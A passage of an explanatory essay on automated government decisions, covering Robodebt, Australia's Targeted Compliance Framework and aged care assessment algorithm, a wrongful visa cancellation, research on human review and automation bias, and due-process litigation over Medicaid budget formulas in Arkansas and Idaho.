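The budget package, of which Robodebt was the main part, was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action in 2020, but the case resumed after the Royal Commission revealed new evidence. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set out a further payment of A$548.5 million. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved the new settlement and called the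 scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

### Was automation to blame?

*Automated States* argues that the fault lay in how officials designed and governed Robodebt and in their neglect of the law, not in automation itself. Australia's benefits agency had used software for decades, and this had protected the quality of decisions while the agency lost experienced staff. The Royal Commission gave more weight to automation, concluding that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm.

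These positions are compatible. People chose an unlawful rule, and some of them concealed the problem. But the old process had a check that did not depend on the honesty of anyone in Canberra, because a compliance officer had to look for actual pay records before raising a debt. Automation removed this check for hundreds of thousands of people. The online system worked so badly that Human Services had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, but involving staff in this way did not restore the check, and averaging continued.

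Robodebt's basic defect was that it lacked legal authority. Lawyers at Social Services caught this in 2014, before launch, by comparing the exact calculation with the statute. Their advice didn't stop the scheme because the proposal could go to Cabinet without it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that such proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended a legal duty for departments to assist the Ombudsman, publication of significant first-level tribunal decisions, and a consistent legal framework for automation. Legislation for such a framework was later proposed.

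The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on responses to the Ombudsman. Both controls still rely on officials to describe a scheme truthfully, since a lawyer cannot object to averaging if the proposal does not mention it. Published tribunal rulings are a stronger safeguard because recipients and their lawyers can use them even if the department is not candid.

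### The Targeted Compliance Framework: a change in the law that never reached the software

Robodebt lacked a legal basis from the beginning. The Targeted Compliance Framework's problems began in April 2022, when Parliament changed the law on cancelling benefits and the agencies did not update the software.

The framework dates from 2018 and penalises people on unemployment benefits who repeatedly fail to do things such as apply for jobs or attend appointments. Private companies that help people find work set most of these requirements and record failures as demerits. A person with enough demerits enters a "penalty zone". The first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After a third, the person loses the payment and must wait four weeks, then apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible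 for the policy, and Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, decides on the penalties.

Before April 2022, the law stated that an official who found no reasonable excuse for the third failure "must" cancel the payment. The amendment replaced "must" with "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be, for example, if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

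The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that when an official found no reasonable excuse and recorded the failure, the system instead cancelled the payment immediately. The software had no step at which the official could decide against cancelling, and officials did not consider whether to cancel on their own initiative. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

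A follow-up, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, when DEWR paused these cancellations. The system cancelled the payments of another 45 people after that date, under a different section of the Act. In the press, Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* adds the two groups together, and IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives 9,642, apparently by including a footnote mark after "964" as another digit.

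These numbers are much smaller than Robodebt's, but each person lost at least four weeks of an income already below the poverty line. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but, on average, 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or difficulty with reading. Officials with a real choice might have had good reason to spare many of them.

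### How two agencies missed one word

DEWR intended the amendment to give existing practice better legal support, so it planned no changes to its processes. Without checking with each other, its policy staff assumed the department's lawyers knew the system cancelled payments automatically, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording required.

Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021, while the bill was still in draft, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on this and other points as critically important. The agencies met within days. DEWR then wrote that the bill was not meant to change any processes, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. DEWR had stated its intention, but the legal effect depended on the words Parliament enacted. The agencies would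 probably have seen the difference if they had followed one case through the software and compared it with the new wording.

Later checks missed the error because they relied on the same assumption. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but nobody had rewritten those rules, so a system that broke the law could still pass. Services Australia checked whether sampled decisions had legal support, but it assumed that the automatic step was lawful.

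The Ombudsman's guide to automated decision-making recommends that agencies test a system against the legislation whenever they modify it, and monitor it throughout its life. Testing after software changes would not have helped here, because nobody had changed the software.

In this case, the software no longer matched the law. To catch such a mismatch, an agency needs a record of which part of the software applies each section of the law, and a rule requiring a new test whenever a section is amended. A single test case might have been enough, such as a person who misses a morning appointment and arrives that afternoon. From April 2022, an official should have decided whether to cancel that person's payment, but the software would have cancelled it automatically.

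In the Dutch agencies that Bovens and Zouridis studied, new laws and new software arrived together, which at least made somebody compare the two. When officials regard an amendment as minor, nothing prompts them to compare it with the software.

### Ten months to press pause

Outside lawyers found the error in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice on it, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman accepted that the position may have been unclear in September but found that DEWR knew enough to act by March. In the Ombudsman's view, the department should have borne the risk itself instead of leaving it with job seekers.

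Waiting for certainty risked much more harm than pausing the penalties. An unnecessary pause would have let some people keep a payment that an official could lawfully have cancelled, but waiting meant that others went on losing a month's income without lawful authority. An agency can decide in advance to suspend an automated penalty whenever there is credible doubt about its legality, until lawyers settle the question.

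Parliament tried to provide a safeguard in the 2022 Act, which required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. More than three years later, DEWR still had not issued one. It had worked on a draft, but after the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier automation failure, it decided to wait for government-wide rules on automated decision-making so that the two would be consistent.

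Compensation was also slow. DEWR first contacted those affected in June 2025, and decided to pay only people who would have kept their benefit if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December it had recommended a total of A$936,124.80 for 651 people, an average of about A$1,440. Anyone it turned down had to send more information, in some cases about events more than three years old. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach unfair because the agencies had made the error. People had also had to find old evidence under Robodebt.

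After the first Ombudsman report, DEWR's secretary said all reductions and cancellations under the framework would stay paused until the department could show that the process was lawful (*Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). The government later announced A$44 million to fix the system, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

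But in all 985 unlawful decisions, an official had already decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. More staff will help only if the new process has them consider the second question and lets them keep the payment going. The software also needs work. The consultancy Deloitte completed a review in June 2025 and could not give assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

### Mr D's visa: nobody would check the record

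In the third case, the software applied a lawful rule to an incomplete record. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a man it calls Mr D, who lived in Australia with his wife and two children. He had applied for a protection visa and held a bridging visa, which let him stay while the government considered his application.

The Department of Home Affairs refused the protection visa, and Mr D asked the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review the refusal. The tribunal split the family's case between two divisions, although Mr D had asked it to hear the matters together. One division decided in his favour and sent his application back to the department for a new decision. Three months later the other division ruled on his wife's case and said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's application because the first division had already dealt with it.

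Home Affairs recorded both rulings, but for the second, staff entered only that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and left out the reason. Under the migration regulations, a bridging visa can end if the holder's application for review did not comply with the law. The system treated the entry as such a case and automatically cancelled Mr D's visa in October 2023, although he had made a valid application and won.

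His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. The department told Mr D to apply again. It rejected his next application, wrongly stating that he had no valid protection visa application awaiting a decision. It rejected another because nobody had revoked the cancellation, though the department itself should have done so and already had all the information it needed.

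Mr D complained several times. His employer had suspended him because he no longer had a visa, and the family had no income. The department replied that it could not review a decision it had already made, and that he should stop sending new complaints about the matter. It granted a visa on his third application, after the family had gone more than two months without income. It did not apologise at the time or tell him about the government's compensation scheme.

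This went wrong because staff refused to doubt the automated output. Mr D's lawyer had already given them the tribunal's decision, and reading it would have revealed the error. The department needed to require staff to open the source document when someone raises a serious question about an automated decision, and to let whoever finds a mistake reverse it or pass it immediately to someone who can. Giving notice before the cancellation would have spared the family only if an official had read the reply.

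An entry form that required the tribunal's reason could have prevented the cancellation, because it would have distinguished "already decided in his favour" from "never validly made". The software could also have held the case for a person to examine, because the file contained one ruling that sent the application back and another that appeared to end it. Either change is simple to make in a rule-based system once someone has thought of the case.

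The Ombudsman's report concerns a single complaint, so it does not show how often such errors occur. It also does not establish why staff refused to check. They may have trusted the computer too much (automation bias), or believed that procedure did not allow them to reopen the decision. The department's replies to Mr D point more towards the second. If so, training staff to be more sceptical would not have been enough, because an official who doubted the cancellation would still have thought nothing could be done. Home Affairs agreed to review how it records tribunal rulings, why the correction took more than two months, and whether its safeguards for automated decisions are sufficient.

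## Can a human reviewer keep control of an automated decision?

A human reviewer can keep control of an automated decision only if they have the power to change it and some way to find out that it is wrong. The officials who dealt with Mr D's visa had the tribunal ruling that proved the system's mistake, but they still acted as if nobody could reverse the cancellation. Other reviewers have the power to change a decision but nothing to check it against. Governments nevertheless treat human oversight as a standard answer to worries about automation. The term covers any arrangement in which a person reviews, approves or can stop an automated output.

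### What a reviewer needs

To keep control, a reviewer needs at least an override, the legal and practical power to replace an automated output with another decision. Either the law or the software can prevent this. From April 2022, the officials who penalised Australian job seekers could legally let a payment continue, but their software had no step for doing so. In Australian aged care, assessors who disagree with an algorithm have no legal power to change its result.

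A reviewer's power is of little use without the information needed to check the decision. A reviewer who has only the output and the data behind it can check whether the software applied its rules, but not whether the data are true. Before Robodebt, compliance officers could check the data because they had the power to question employers.

Checking also takes time. If an agency asks one official to review 10,000 outputs at ten minutes each, the work takes about 1,667 hours, roughly a working year. At one minute each it takes about a month, but hardly anyone can open a source document and compare it with the file in a minute. An auditor can learn a lot about a review process from the number of cases each reviewer handles in a day.

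Reviewers need to understand both the subject matter and the tool. A nurse may see that a patient needs more help than a score indicates, but not know which kinds of cases the tool handles badly.

The reviewer must also be able to disagree as easily as agree. If an official can accept an output with one click but has to justify any other decision in writing, busy staff will tend to accept it. Supervisors can also discourage disagreement in one direction only, as at ICE, where they became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone.

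### What governments ask of reviewers

Official policies rarely spell out these conditions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents from around the world: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. It sorts them by the role they give the human.

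Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as EU data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, including all ten documents about the American tools and Canada's directive, which requires a person to make the final decision where the likely impact is high. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, to rule out rubber-stamping, but none defines the word precisely.

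Green objects that a ban on solely automated decisions misses most of the tools that cause public outcry, because in courts and child welfare offices a person already makes the final decision. Such a ban also gives agencies a reason to add a token reviewer. The SCHUFA ruling and the US test for high-impact AI have since narrowed this loophole, because both depend on how much a decision relies on the system's output.

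Many of the laws let people request a human review after an automated decision. Green objects that this leaves the work to people the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right or have the means to use it. Even a successful request can take a long time, which is hard on a family without income.

The guidance on meaningful involvement comes closest to defining the reviewer's job. Taken together, it calls for reviewers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information rather than rely on its output. Green's main claim is that even these conditions would achieve little. Officials in high-stakes settings can usually disagree already and tend to do so in the wrong cases, and the other two conditions are either unhelpful or very hard to meet.

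### How people use algorithmic advice

Some of the most recent experiments in Green's review tested whether people oversee an algorithm better when they understand it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its errors. Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can lead people to trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Reviewers may treat an explanation as a sign of quality without checking its content.

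A score can also change how people weigh the factors in a decision. In simulated decisions about pretrial release and sentencing, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. Green and Chen (2021) found that people did this without realising it. A judge may therefore sincerely report having considered everything, even if the score changed how they weighed it.

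In practice, judges in several US jurisdictions regularly overrode risk tools' recommendations to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. Studies including Stevenson and Doleac (2021) also found that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The extra detentions do not by themselves prove bad judgement, because a judge may know something the tool does not take into account. The racial gap is much harder to defend, and it means judges added bias to whatever bias the scores already had.

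Reviewers can also trust a system too much. Fussey and Murray (2020) found that London police officers using live face recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. The officers' task was to check the system, and nobody had ordered them to follow it.

The officers showed automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Psychologists divide it into omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it. Skitka and colleagues had described both by 1999. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and found that training reduces parts of automation bias, but that it persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output.

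Judges who override too much and police officers who accept too much both struggle to tell when the algorithm is wrong. Green traces this to a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An agency adopts a system because it performs better than its staff, at least in some respects, and then asks the same staff to check its work, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

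Green accepts, though, that algorithmic advice can make human predictions more accurate. An official with a tool may do better than one without it but still worse than the tool alone, because the official overrides it in the wrong cases. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the agency would otherwise do.

His evidence has limits too. Many of the experiments used laypeople or invented cases, and all the experiments predate the language models that now summarise files for caseworkers. Most concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check at the time. They give much less reason to doubt human review of mistakes that can be checked against a document, like the one in Mr D's file.

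### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can catch many mistakes and still increase the total by reversing correct decisions. Suppose that software produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones, leaving 100, but also reverses 3% of the 9,800 correct ones, adding 294 errors. The total rises from 200 to 394.

A reviewer with perfect detection would not solve the problem. Catching all 200 errors while still reversing 3% of the correct outputs would leave 294. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses, review reduces the number of errors only when:

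*c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*)

With 2% of outputs wrong and half of them caught, *r* has to stay below about 1.02%. The result changes a good deal with the quality of the tool and the choice of cases:

| Situation | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 100 | 294 | 394 |
| Reviewer wrongly reverses only 0.5% of correct outputs | 200 | 100 | 49 | 149 |
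| Tool is wrong in 20% of cases | 2,000 | 1,000 | 240 | 1,240 |
| Reviewer sees only 1,000 doubtful cases, which include 100 of the errors | 200 | 50 | 27 | 177 |

Review helps most when the tool is poor. Green would say that the agency should then fix the tool or stop using it, since 1,240 errors is still a bad result. When the tool is good, an agency gains more by sending reviewers only the doubtful cases than by having them look at everything, if it can identify those cases.

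The table gives every error equal weight, which an agency might not want to do. If the 100 corrected errors were wrongful refusals of a benefit and the 294 new ones were payments to people who did not qualify, some governments would accept the exchange, but they would have to consider a wrongful refusal nearly three times as bad as a wrongful payment.

The example also shows why a high override rate is a poor measure of control. Under guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and European data protection authorities, regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The reviewer in the original example disagrees in 394 cases and so looks independent, but about three-quarters of those reversals are mistakes. An agency needs to know how often its reviewers are right when they disagree.

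### How oversight can make a weak system look safe

Green also objects that promising human oversight makes people less critical of the tool itself. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. Because the court was worried about errors and bias in such tools, it required a list of these concerns to accompany the score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

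Green argues that this reasoning is circular, because a score is pointless unless it changes sentences, and if it does change them, it has to be good enough for that purpose. This is slightly unfair to the court, since a score can be irrelevant in one case and useful in another. But he is right that neither the warning nor the discretion made the scores more accurate.

Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who review a system's output. Detroit police arrested a man based on a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the force's leaders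 had decided to use such an unreliable tool in criminal investigations.

Agencies can praise a tool as better than humans, yet defend it by pointing to the human's role. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive. The service promoted the algorithm as objective and precise, but called its output a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits. Officials could be accused of subjectivity if they depart from the output and of not thinking if they follow it.

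Green would therefore require agencies to justify each tool, provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the tool. He does not want governments simply to remove the human and let the algorithm decide.

### When human review has helped

The clearest success in Green's review comes from Allegheny County, where call screeners use the family risk score described earlier when they decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors, even though the county requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. It probably helped that they also had the report about the child, which gave them a basis for doubting a score.

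Several experiments, including one by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), found that people make better use of an algorithm if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The reviewer then has their own opinion to compare with the output. This takes more time because the official has to do the original job as well as the checking, and an agency that automated to save staff may not want to pay for it. Green also thinks it is worth testing tools that provide relevant information without making a recommendation.

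An agency can test whether its reviewers help by giving them past cases in which the right answer is known, including some with deliberate errors. It can then measure how often they correct errors and how often they reverse correct outputs, which are the two rates in the formula above. The test is easier for facts and legal rules than for predictions, because a past decision often affects the outcome needed to check the prediction. For example, nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released.

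### Australia's aged care algorithm

In Australia, by contrast, assessors in home care for older people gather the facts but cannot change the result. The Support at Home program, which began in November 2025, pays for services that help people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a structured digital assessment of physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. One algorithm then uses the answers to set the level of funding, and another uses them to set a priority category, which affects how long the person waits.

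The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. The algorithm assigns each person to one of eight funding levels, which range from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A person placed one level too low loses between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

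The best way to design such rules would be to assess a large number of people, record what care they needed and check whether that care produced good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Experts instead estimated how much support a person with particular answers would need. The IAT also combines 11 separately validated tools, each with its own error rate. The Hindustan Times article argues that these errors compound. Some may also cancel out, and only a comparison with people's actual needs would show how accurate the final level is.

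Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant and member of the group that designed the IAT, said that assessors' notes and adjustments were meant to count. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had been told they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results, but lost this power when the program launched. Officials were aware of the issue before the launch. An internal email of 14 October 2025, marked as highly important, had the subject "Dot points on override" (Department of Health and Aged Care, 2026).

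Senator Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, pointed out that a user guide tells assessors they cannot override the classification, but the rule it refers them to does not mention overrides. He sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, and said nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would impose a ban. But an official needs legal authority to substitute a decision, even if no rule forbids it, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman later concluded that the law gives assessors no such authority.

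Assessors still help prepare a support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits set by the algorithm's result. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint to the Ombudsman from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease. She had considerable needs, but the system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months. An assessor who thought the wait was dangerous could not have moved her up the queue.

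### What the reviews and the Ombudsman found

About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment by the time of the Hindustan Times article, a small number for a system that handled more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. This does not show that the assessments were accurate, because applicants often do not know how the algorithm reached its result, and an appeal can be slow and stressful.

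Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, so they changed about 59% of the decisions they ruled on. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong results among all applicants is probably much lower. The figures also do not show whether the fault was in the algorithm or in the answers the assessor entered.

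In April 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported it and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

Anderson published his report on 26 October. He found that the health department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not adequately explain how answers turned into results, and he called the IAT a "technological black box". The algorithm is made of written rules that an expert could in principle follow, but it was obscure because the department had not published them. The department released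 information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. The first was to publish business rules and algorithms, explain automated decisions in plain language and give people a way to seek review. The second was for a body to monitor and audit these decisions.

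The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) accuses the algorithm of "consistently underassessing" need. That may be true, but nobody has yet measured it. Ageing Australia, an industry body, has collected more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes. These are enough to show that there must be some way to correct wrong outcomes, but not how many other people need it.

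### Consistency on a limited budget

The department argues that aged care funding is limited and that standard assessments share it out consistently and fairly. Some critics give this argument too little weight. If one assessor is generous and another strict, two people with the same needs get different amounts of care. With a fixed budget, a higher level of care for one person can mean a longer wait for someone else. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

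In the same article, Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament, said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, attributed the underspending to providers' limited capacity. If he is right, money was not the only constraint, and a cap on overrides would do little to relieve the shortage of capacity.

The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023, and said the 200,000 assessments had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Trials of the questions can show whether assessors record similar answers about similar people, but not whether the current rules turn those answers into the right amount of care.

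Assessors keep some discretion even without an override, because they still decide how to record what they see. One who expects a bad result could describe a person's needs as slightly more severe than they are. Dutch front-line staff influenced automated decisions in this way. Such changes are harder to trace than an open override, which leaves a record, because a changed answer looks like any other.

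However, the Ombudsman also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Assessors have the great advantage of having met the applicant, but they need clinical skill to override a decision on clinical grounds. The department would have to check their qualifications before the power to override could work as intended.

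### Overrides in every case or only in exceptional ones

The Senate passed a bill to restore the override on 2 July 2026, despite the government's opposition. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn results they believed understated a person's needs or priority, require more transparent decision notices, and allow people assessed since 1 November 2025 to get a backdated reassessment. The bill has not changed the law that assessors work under.

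The proposed override would let assessors raise a person's level of care but not lower it. This would protect people from receiving too little care, the more dangerous mistake, but would leave levels that were too high uncorrected. Total spending or waiting times would therefore tend to rise, even if assessors were right every time.

Before the vote, the government offered human intervention in "outlier" cases. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that Rae promised to develop a mechanism for contested decisions over the winter. The government had already exempted people with motor neurone disease and temporarily allowed double assessments, which the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, took as an admission that the algorithm did not work. The motor neurone disease exemption does little for people with other rare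 or fast-moving conditions.

The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let the officials who make assessment decisions replace a result with their own decision when it is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for escalating complex cases. A month later, a Senate committee sided with the Ombudsman and recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Head Topics adds that the committee wanted clinicians to be able to do this at the point of assessment. These findings were interim, and the inquiry will continue until November 2027.

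The government plans to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Based on the arithmetic above, having reviewers concentrate on a few cases can work well, but only if the cases that need review reach them. An assessor who has just met the applicant is probably best placed to spot those cases. If applicants have to request a review themselves, those too ill or confused to do so may never get one.

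Letting assessors override the algorithm if they give written reasons and a second official approves, as in Allegheny County, would be a reasonable compromise. The department could then reassess a random sample of cases, both with and without overrides, to learn whether the algorithm or the assessor was right more often. The department has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, but the results are not due until the first half of 2027, so the government will probably have to decide who qualifies for the January route before it knows how often the algorithm is wrong.

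## What must an affected person be told, and how can they contest the decision?

An affected person needs to know that software shaped the decision, which facts and rules produced it, and how to get it changed before it does harm. A review route like the one planned for Australian aged care helps only applicants who can tell that something is wrong. Many cannot, because the letter they receive doesn't explain how the agency reached its decision.

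Procedural fairness, called due process in the United States, covers what an agency must tell an affected person and how that person can contest the decision. Its rules govern how the agency decides, so the agency can break them even if the decision is right.

### The steps of a fair procedure

Suppose the agency in the earlier example has told Doyle, the delivery driver, to repay part of a housing allowance. Under a fair procedure, the agency would have started by telling Doyle, on the application form and again in the decision letter, that software compares declared income with tax records and calculates the allowance. Otherwise Doyle may blame a caseworker and look for the wrong kind of mistake.

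The letter should also give reasons specific to the case, since "Your income has changed" could apply to thousands of people. It could state that tax records show earnings of $6,000 from March to May, that Doyle declared $4,500, and that under the rules Doyle must repay 40 cents of allowance for each undeclared dollar, for a debt of $600. Doyle can then check both income figures and the rule.

To do that, Doyle needs access to the data. The employer's entry might show that the extra $1,500 was reimbursement for fuel. Doyle also needs time to point this out before the agency starts deducting instalments, because a later hearing can restore the money but cannot undo an eviction.

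If the agency rejects the explanation, an appeal should go to someone who can change the amount and who does more than confirm that the software worked as designed. If the matching program counts all fuel repayments as income, the agency should find the other drivers it treated this way and cancel their debts too, even if they never complained.

The law varies in how much of this it requires. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, but in *Mathews* it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later. Two home-care programs later raised the question of how these principles apply when a formula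 determines a cut in benefits.

### Arkansas: better letters, same formula

Arkansas Medicaid, the state's public health insurance program for people on low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled and older people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, and almost half of the recipients lost services, according to *Elder v. Gillespie*, a 2022 ruling by the federal Eighth Circuit appeals court.

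An assessor still visited and asked a long list of questions. The software used about 60 of the answers to sort people into groups through a kind of flowchart, and everyone in a group got the same number of hours. For some people, scoring a three instead of a four on one item meant dozens fewer hours a month. State officials defended the change as a way to end favouritism and arbitrary decisions by nurses. But the algorithm only ranked the groups by need, and the state chose how many hours each group got.

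Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had her weekly Medicaid hours cut from 46 to 35. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had his cut from 56 to 32, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports. They sued in federal court. According to their lawyer, nurses asked about the cuts could only say that the computer had made them.

The explanation came out at trial, when the algorithm's designer agreed to work through Jacobs's answers by hand. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The company that installed the system had miscoded cerebral palsy and chosen a version that left out diabetes. The Markup (2020) reports that hundreds of people lost hours because of these faults. The designer disputes that leaving out diabetes was an error, since New York uses the same version, but the company accepted blame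 for the cerebral palsy fault.

A better letter would probably not have exposed either problem, because the agency did not know about them. Its staff could have explained only what they believed the software did.

In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas dealt mainly with the notice letters. It ruled for Jacobs on notice but rejected her claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards, meaning criteria clear enough for a person to find out and argue about. The court required the notices to use plain language, explain why the person's hours had fallen, refer to the method, and give as much detail as was practicable about the person's health. The department rewrote its notices and kept using the algorithm.

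A separate case in the state courts went further and challenged how Arkansas had adopted the method. Seven recipients alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them and held that they could sue without first going through the agency's own appeals, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the method for every recipient in the state until the department adopted it properly. The judge found that the department's original public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services.

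That kind of notice goes to the public before a rule takes effect, and here it protected far more people than the right to a personal explanation did. The protection was fragile, though. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that state legislators approved an emergency rule on the formula the same week, and that federal Medicaid officials ruled out a return to nurses' discretion, which they called a "subjective methodology".

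In 2019 Arkansas switched to another algorithmic assessment tool. The recipients' lawyers write in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the new tool found 30% of the people on the program ineligible for any care. Under Medicaid rules the state must give at least ten days' warning of a cut, and if the person appeals in time, care must continue until the hearing is over. Three recipients alleged that the department had programmed its computers to make the cut by the tenth day whether or not the person had appealed. Two of them went without services for about three months and the third for about two. The department admitted cutting off their care too early but called it a mistake.

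The Eighth Circuit let their suit proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. It held that the right to adequate notice was clearly established, so officials who violate it may have to pay damages themselves. If the allegations are true, people were denied a legal right because nobody had built it into the software. Adding a step that checks for an appeal before the system reduces anyone's hours would fix this.

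### Idaho: a calculation without a reason

Idaho's program serves adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for a place in an institution but live at home or in the community. It had 3,288 participants in July 2013. Each year an assessor records a person's needs, and the state's budget tool, a statistical model, turns them into a spending limit:

budget = constant + the sum of the amounts for each recorded characteristic

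The tool can subtract amounts as well as add them. For one participant, K.C., it started in 2011 with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. The result was $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

Earlier that year the constant had been $54,965.65. The department lowered it when it added living situation to the formula, changed the other weights, and stopped counting a need for help with mobility. Many people's budgets fell that autumn. According to the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the letters gave each person's new budget and said only that it came from their needs inventory and case file.

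Twelve recipients sued in January 2012. State officials at first called the formula a trade secret, then offered to share the budget information if the plaintiffs promised to keep it confidential (Associated Press, 2016). The plaintiffs refused.

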